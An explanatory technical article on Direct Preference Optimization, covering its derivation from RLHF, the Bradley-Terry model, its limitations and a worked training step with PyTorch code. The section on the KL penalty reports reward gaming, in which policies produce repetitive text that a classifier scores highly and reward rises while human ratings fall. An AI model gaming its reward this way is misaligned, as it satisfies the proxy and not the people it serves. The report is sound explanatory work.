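# Direct Preference Optimization: how it trains on pairs of outputs, and where it is limited to text

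## What DPO is for, and the ideas it builds on

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a generative model, usually a language model, on human choices between pairs of outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on such choices.

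DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a pair of summaries drawn at random from its comparisons on Reddit posts. In the post, a dog owner says that local fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments. Only a drug called Comfortis still works, and the owner has read that some dogs react badly to it. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist. The other is not very good either, but it includes a request for information on Comfortis. Suppose a labeler picks the second. DPO then adjusts the model's weights so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. After training on tens of thousands of such pairs, the model should be more likely to write summaries like those that labelers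 pick, including for posts that were not in the training data.

DPO is not limited to text as a method. The 2023 experiments used only text, but researchers have since applied DPO to models that read images and to models that generate them. OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service accepts DPO data only as text.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

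$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. So a language model is a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. Researchers call the model under training the policy, a word they take from reinforcement learning.

Products of many probabilities are tiny. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which computers handle better. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Each extra token can only lower the total, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. Logs also make it easy to compare two models on the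 same response. Subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's gives the log of the ratio between their probabilities, and DPO relies on this subtraction throughout.

### What imitation leaves out

The simplest way to steer a pretrained model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each response. The loss for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Nearly every pipeline starts with SFT, including most that use DPO, because a pretrained model will often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

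SFT is limited because it treats all departures from the example alike. Stiennon and colleagues point out that its loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model towards every demonstration in the data, including bad ones. Raising the probability of a demonstration lowers the total probability of all other answers, since probabilities add up to one, but the loss doesn't target any particular wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it without asserting it half the time. A pair with the misconception as the rejected output teaches this more directly than a set of correct answers does. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) similarly explains that SFT updates the model token by token towards one specific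 response, while preference training compares whole responses and includes negative feedback.

### Why comparisons, and how to model them

In principle, a score out of ten carries more information than a choice between two answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used scores in an early version of their work but gave them up. Good labelers often used the scale differently. When scores bunched around 7 and 8, a lazy worker could pass quality control with a simple strategy. Labelers' standards also drifted during training as the model's samples changed. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, and on synthetic tasks Ziegler and colleagues found them almost as useful as absolute scores.

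Demonstrations are even more expensive, because someone has to write them well. Stiennon and colleagues considered spending an equal amount of labeler time on demonstrations for a fair baseline, but decided it would be too expensive.

Comparisons are still noisy. In the summarization data, two labelers judging the same pair agreed 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the subset they checked. On one hard pair, four workers chose one summary and three chose the other. A useful model of preferences therefore has to treat each choice as partly random.

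The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, the reward, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, the probability that its output is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same 0.73 as rewards of 1 and 0. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

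These are strong assumptions. Giving each response a single score rules out circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The formula also does not distinguish one person who wavers from several people who want different things. In either case, a four-to-three split becomes a reward gap of about 0.29. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

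### RLHF before DPO

Ziegler and colleagues put together most of the three-stage recipe in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues refined it a year later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied the recipe to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same methods, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

First comes SFT, on roughly 10,000 examples in InstructGPT's case by Lambert's count.

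Next, people compare responses sampled from the model, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Its loss comes straight from Bradley-Terry. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

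The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts.

In the last stage the policy writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers need reinforcement learning here because a response is a string of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient descent cannot pass a derivative back through the act of picking one. The quantity to maximize is

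$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

that is, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

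To see how β works, suppose only two responses are possible, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Raising the better one's probability to 0.9 increases expected reward by 0.4, at a KL divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.04, so the change clearly raises the objective. With β at 1, the same change barely raises the objective, and raising the probability to 1 would leave it lower than at the start, because expected reward would increase by 0.5 but the penalty would be 0.69.

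In practice β is often small. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, and their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached a KL divergence of 14 from the SFT model. Its summaries were thus typically about a million times as probable under that policy as under the SFT model, which is a factor of about 1.4 per token over forty-odd tokens.

### Why the penalty is there

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model only approximates human judgment and was fitted to a limited range of text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using as the reward an automatic classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded. The policy learned to produce strings of disconnected words, repeating "easily" and "instantly" many times, and the classifier rated this text 99.97% positive.

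Stiennon and colleagues looked for the same effect with real labelers. They trained a series of policies against one reward model at different values of β and had people judge the resulting summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization, human ratings fell while predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

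The penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied. Maximizing reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis, makes this point central and treats the penalized objective as a form of Bayesian inference. In this view, the reference model is a prior, the reward is evidence that updates it, and the goal is a distribution over good responses rather than a single best one. This makes the penalty part of the problem's definition, whereas most of the earlier papers present it as a safeguard.

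A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code at OpenAI illustrates how much of the model's fluency comes from the reference model. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, which on its own would have produced nonsense. But it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while optimizing for the text labelers liked least. Labelers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model ended up writing only coherent, sexually explicit text.

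### The costs DPO set out to remove

RLHF worked in the summarization study. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of that preference was due to length, since the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the preference rate by only about five points. The comparison does not account for the labelers' time, and the SFT model did not get an equal share of it.

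But the machinery was heavy. Rafailov and colleagues aimed at three parts of it.

One difficulty was the need to train a second model. In the summarization study, the reward model was as large as the policy, and PPO needed another network of the same size, the value function, which stabilizes the updates by predicting how much reward to expect. With the frozen reference model, that made four networks to manage. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to reduce this burden by having the reward model and policy share weights, but could not get it to work because they had at most 60,000 labeled examples for the reward model and two million sampled responses for the policy.

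Another was sampling during training. PPO learns from text that the current policy has just generated, so the policy has to keep producing text, one token at a time, throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues sampled a million summaries to train each of their main policies, and reinforcement learning for the larger one took about 320 GPU-days.

PPO was also hard to tune. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they added a controller that adjusted β during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of PPO's instability to noisy gradient estimates. A well-trained value function would reduce that noise, but it can be hard to train.

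DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, the reference model and β. It drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop, and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of pairs with a loss much like the reward model's. It does not reduce the human work of labeling, which took thousands of hours in the summarization study.

Reports differ on how much tuning DPO needs. Rafailov and colleagues report good results with almost no tuning. Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model trained with DPO appeared for months after the paper came out in May 2023, and that the models that finally made DPO well known all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate.

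## From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues justify dropping the separate reward model algebraically. For any reward, there is a formula for the policy that maximizes RLHF's penalized objective. Solving this formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model, β and the pairs.

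Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it ranks them in the reverse order of their rewards.

### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward minus the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

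Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize. Since $r/\beta$ is the same as $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can join the reference model inside a logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi - \log q$ for some second distribution $q$. In the place of $q$ is the reference model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, a factor that grows with the reward. It isn't a distribution, though, because the products don't generally add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, introduces the partition function to fix exactly this. It is the sum of the products,

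$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and dividing by it gives a true distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π, so only the first term changes with the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is Gibbs' inequality, and it follows from $\log t \le t - 1$. For $t = \pi^*/\pi$, the average of $\log t$ under π is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the inequality shows that it is at most $\sum \pi^* - \sum \pi$, which is zero. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

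| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability (previous row ÷ 2.793) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log of optimal ÷ reference probability | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

In the example, Z is 2.793. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a KL divergence of 0.323, so it scores 1.027 on the objective, which equals the logarithm of Z. The reference model scores 0.7. A policy that always answered C would score 0.391, because its reward of 2 would be reduced by a KL penalty of 1.609. Lowering β moves the optimum towards C, whose probability rises to 0.801 at β = 0.5 and to more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

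Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses of fifty tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

The second step is to take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

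The first term compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, which takes little compute. It is positive when the policy's probability is higher and negative when it is lower. Rafailov and colleagues treat this term as a reward in its own right, usually called the implicit reward and written $\hat{r}(x,y)$.

In the last row of the table, each log-ratio is the true reward minus 1.027. The differences between the log-ratios therefore exactly equal the differences between the rewards, which are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, though the log-ratios don't give the rewards themselves. Anyone who knew β and the two sets of probabilities could calculate how much better C is than A without seeing a reward.

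### The loss

Differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. When the expression for the reward goes into it, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once for each response and cancels, which leaves only the implicit rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The partition function Z(x), an intractable sum, cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompts contained different images, each response would have its own partition function, and the two would not cancel. Z(x) also cancels for rankings of several responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for these rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

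The optimal policy is still unknown, so the last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place, where θ stands for the model's weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and in practice it means minimizing the average negative log-probability of the choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

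Here $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ is the implicit reward of the policy being trained. The DPO loss is the RLHF reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The quantity inside σ is called the margin.

Disagreement among labelers determines how large the margin should be. Suppose many people compare B and C, and 73.1% of them pick C, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. At a margin of 1, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.582. At a margin of 3, it rises to 0.855, because the 27% of labels that favour B now add much more to the loss. If the margins for all the pairs are right, the three probabilities must be 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, since no other values have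 the required ratios and add up to one. With only one label per pair, there is no disagreement to limit the margin, which leads to an objection discussed later.

### Why a language model is "secretly a reward model"

The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is based on a theorem about which rewards can be written as a log-ratio. This form seems restrictive because a reward model can output any number for any response, whereas the log-ratios have to come from probabilities that add up to one.

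The restriction is harmless because it removes only information that preference data cannot supply and that does not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues put two reward functions in the same equivalence class if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are in the same class as 5, 6 and 7. Both sets imply the same preference probabilities, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Both also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding 5 to every reward multiplies both Z and each product in the table by $e^5$.

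According to Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy π, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof starts with any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$. The result is in the same class because the amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, and it equals $\beta \log (\pi^* / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ by the formula for the reward.

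Each class has exactly one such member. If it had two, their policies would differ by a factor that depended only on the prompt. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor would have to be 1 and the two members would be the same. For the class that contains the rewards 0, 1 and 2, this member is −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

Conversely, any policy that gives every response some probability is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. So a fine-tuned model and its reference model together form a reward model. To score a response, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's and multiply by β. These scores can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt. A response with an implicit reward of 0.9 is not necessarily better than a response to another prompt with 0.5, because the scores leave out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which can differ between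 prompts.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

In theory, then, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. For this to hold in practice, people's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs have to cover the responses that matter, the network has to be able to represent the optimal policy, and training has to find it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual claim of equivalence is strong, because it requires the implicit reward to match the true one for every prompt and every response. Supervised learning can at best make the implicit reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

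### When choices do not follow Bradley-Terry

RLHF and DPO both fit the Bradley-Terry model of choice, so both tend to go wrong when that model is wrong. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) treats DPO as a voting rule and finds a single best policy without assuming that Bradley-Terry is true. The result relies on a condition from a 1957 paper by Ford, roughly that in every group of responses, at least one loses a comparison to a response outside the group. It is still in doubt whether that policy is a good one.

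*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same implicit reward, so DPO leaves the trained model the same as the reference model.

Differences between people can cause larger errors. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a population in which a small minority values one response highly and everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives. Suppose a tenth of users value a response 20 points above its rival and the rest value it 1 point below. The response is 1.1 points better on average, but it wins only 34% of comparisons because a strong preference counts as at most one choice. The fitted reward gap is therefore −0.65. More data of the same kind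 would not help, and RLHF's reward model would have the same error.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), when users' preferences differ, DPO ranks responses by a kind of Borda count, based on how often each response is preferred to the alternatives it is compared with. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In one example with several types of user, DPO favours medium-length summaries that no type strongly prefers.

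Pairs alone aren't enough to identify the hidden groups of labelers either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants that try to account for differences among labelers. EM-DPO learns the different types of preference and a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO then picks the policy that minimizes the worst-served group's regret.

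### When the pairs miss important responses

Suppose labelers compare A and B any number of times but never see C. The loss then fixes only the ratio of B's probability to A's, at 1.63. The optimal policy therefore has the same loss as any other policy with that ratio, whether that policy gives C a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 between A and B, or gives C a probability of 0.01.

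*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be produced by RLHF. In the paper's counterexample, DPO assigns a probability of 0.9 to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Theorem 1 rules out zero probabilities, and language models do not normally produce them, but the case of A, B and C has the same problem even though none of its probabilities are zero. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the pairs, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept the probabilities of missing responses low.

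RLHF's reward model has no information about C either. But in RLHF the policy generates responses during training, so if it drifts towards C, the KL penalty applies to C. DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such limit. Its guarantee requires a condition they call global coverage, which means that no policy the model could represent makes any response more than some fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does.

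One proposed remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, DPO ended at a KL divergence of 69 from the reference model and HyPO at 49. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 44% for DPO and 50.5% for HyPO. HyPO still needs no reward model, but unlike DPO it requires sampling from the policy during training.

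### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of $\pi^*$ assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately. In a real network the same weights affect all responses, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then settles on whichever reward the policy can express that is closest to the true reward, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

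They give an example with three responses, D, E and F, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and the probabilities of D, E and F are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising D's probability therefore lowers that of E, the best response. θ starts at 0, where all three are equally probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between D and F, training raises θ because D is better than F. With β at 10, θ ends near 0.1, E's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. This happens even with unlimited, accurate data and perfect training. If most comparisons were between D and E, θ would fall and expected reward would rise. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't finish below its starting point, because the unchanged model is always one of the available policies.

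Their fix, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss that absorb the part of the reward the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The original model got 25% right, DPO 27% and AuxDPO 39%. The gain fits their diagnosis, though the extra variables might help for other reasons.

Reward models can also be too weak for their task. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out who wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization:

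| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

Shi and colleagues tested the two unequal cases on GPT-2 Large, using a version of DPO that gathers fresh pairs as it trains. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. A weak reward model is a realistic possibility, since InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

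But Shi and colleagues argue that, for models of equal size, the policy is harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model only scores a finished response, while a DPO policy has to express that score through the probabilities of individual tokens. Even a simple reward can require complicated token probabilities, because the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference model would continue from it.

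### When training falls short of the optimum

A more complicated target also takes more data to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, DPO's error is proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model fitted with a method that exploits this sparsity can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, fitting the reward model takes roughly a fourteenth as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real pairs, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

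In the derivation, only β and the reward determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, but in practice the length of training matters too. Song and colleagues ran DPO for five passes over the summarization data and found that overfitting moved the policy further from the reference model than it did with HyPO.

The optimal policy may still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.9, and the chosen response's reward is higher by 1. With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by $e$ (about 2.72), which leaves the rejected response more than six times as probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cases like this that the two methods optimize different objectives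 unless the optimal policy favours the chosen response.

That claim is too strong. No step of the derivation requires the chosen response to be more probable than the rejected one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum has the same flaw. Their argument does show that a low DPO loss means the policy has improved on the reference model, which may not be enough if the reference model was badly wrong. Their alternative requires a larger margin, especially for pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, compared with 28.9% for DPO.

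## One training step, worked through

A training step takes a batch of preference pairs and slightly changes the policy's weights. For each pair, the loss uses only four numbers, the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each give to the chosen and the rejected response.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response −42 and the rejected one −40. Before training, then, the rejected response is about 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one, since $e^2$ is about 7.4. The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so it gives the same two values. Many steps later, after training on this pair and thousands of others, the policy gives −41 and −45. With β at 0.1, the calculation is:

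| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability: chosen, rejected | −42, −40 | −41, −45 |
| Reference model's log-probability: chosen, rejected | −42, −40 | −42, −40 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference): chosen, rejected | 0, 0 | 1, −5 |
| Implicit reward (β × log-ratio): chosen, rejected | 0, 0 | 0.1, −0.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 |
| Loss, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ | 0.693 | 0.437 |

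At the start, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair and every β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the later margin of 0.6 means a labeler would prefer the chosen response with 65% probability.

The chosen response is now about 55 times as probable as the rejected one, mostly because the rejected one became about 150 times less probable. The chosen one became only 2.7 times more probable. This is typical, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used open-source implementation.

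### Where the four numbers come from

To get a response's log-probability, the program appends the response to the prompt, runs the whole text through the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of only the response's tokens. The text already exists, so the network can process all positions at once. Unlike in PPO, the policy generates no text during training.

The reference model never changes, so its two numbers for each pair stay the same throughout training. The program can compute them once, store them, and remove the reference model from memory before training starts. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half. For a dataset of 64,000 pairs, the program stores 128,000 numbers instead of keeping a second model with billions of weights loaded.

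Hugging Face's trainer cuts every sequence to 1,024 tokens by default, so the log-probability of a long response may cover only its beginning.

### The loss in code

In PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, the rest of the step takes a few lines:

```python
chosen_ratio = policy_chosen - ref_chosen          # -41 - (-42) = 1
rejected_ratio = policy_rejected - ref_rejected    # -45 - (-40) = -5
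margin = beta * (chosen_ratio - rejected_ratio)    # 0.1 * 6 = 0.6
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()                # 0.437
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
optimizer.zero_grad()
```

Each variable in the first three lines holds one value per pair in the batch. The first two lines compute the log-ratios by subtraction, and the third turns them into margins. The fourth computes the loss and averages it over the batch. It uses a single function for $\log \sigma$ because computing σ first could round a tiny probability to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

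The call to `backward` computes the gradient, which gives the direction each weight would have to move to raise the loss. The optimizer then moves the weights the other way, and the last line clears the gradient before the next batch.

Rafailov and colleagues' published code does the subtractions in a different order. It first takes chosen minus rejected for each model, which gives 4 for the policy and −2 for the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's result from the policy's again gives 6.

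### The gradient and its weight

Write $u$ for the margin. The derivative of σ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{du}\big[-\log \sigma(u)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))}{\sigma(u)} = -(1-\sigma(u)) = -\sigma(-u)$$

The margin depends on the weights θ only through the policy's two log-probabilities, because the reference model's values are constants and drop out:

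$$\nabla_\theta u = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This matches the formula in the main text of the DPO paper. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the chosen and rejected responses the wrong way round inside σ.

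The first term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as SFT would. The second term does the reverse, lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. If both responses begin with the same words, the terms cancel there, and training acts only from the first token where the responses differ. After that point, the gradient lowers the log-probability of every token in the rejected response, including good ones. The two terms also act on the same weights, so the chosen response can lose probability too. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and a later section covers it.

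The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, even though the reference model may already assign a much higher probability to one response. In this example, it has fallen to 0.354 by the time the margin is 0.6. A pair that the implicit rewards badly misrank, with a margin of −3, has a weight of 0.953, about twenty times the 0.047 of a well-ranked pair with a margin of 3. This weighting is a drawback when labels are wrong, because mislabeled pairs end up with negative margins, and therefore some of the largest weights, as the policy learns the general pattern in the data.

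Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, by maximizing the log-probability of the chosen response and minimizing that of the rejected one. They kept this version as a baseline for a film-review sentiment task, but dropped it for summarization and dialogue because its responses were mostly meaningless. For a Reddit post about a girlfriend who had not replied to messages, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit.

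They attribute this to unconstrained minimization. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a model can always improve on the unweighted objective by making the rejected response less probable. In the worked example, if the rejected response fell from −45 to −450, its weight under DPO would be about $10^{-18}$, and the pair would have stopped affecting training long before that. Without the weight, the pair would still affect training as strongly as it did at the start.

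Removing the weight doesn't always ruin a model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) divides the loss by β and shows that, as β approaches zero, the result becomes the same unweighted objective. Training on this objective was less stable than training with any positive β, but the paper doesn't report a collapse like the one in the summarization test. Kruzhilov trained only small sets of parameters added to the model, which may have limited the damage.

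### What β changes

β scales the log-ratios and also multiplies the gradient. The table shows the later state of the worked example, where the gap between the two log-ratios is 6, for three values of β:

| β | Margin | Loss | Weight | β × weight | Gap needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.664 | 0.485 | 0.0049 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.354 | 0.035 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |

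With β at 1, the loss on this pair is almost zero, so the pair has little further effect on training. With β at 0.01, the same change in the policy barely reduces the loss.

The last column shows how far the policy should move if 73% of labelers prefer the chosen response. In that case, the best margin is 1. With β at 1, the gap between the log-ratios should be 1, and the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. With β at 0.1, the gap should be 10, which would make the chosen response about 3,000 times as probable as the rejected one. With β at 0.01, the ratio of the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about $10^{43}$. A small β therefore allows the policy to move much further from the reference model.

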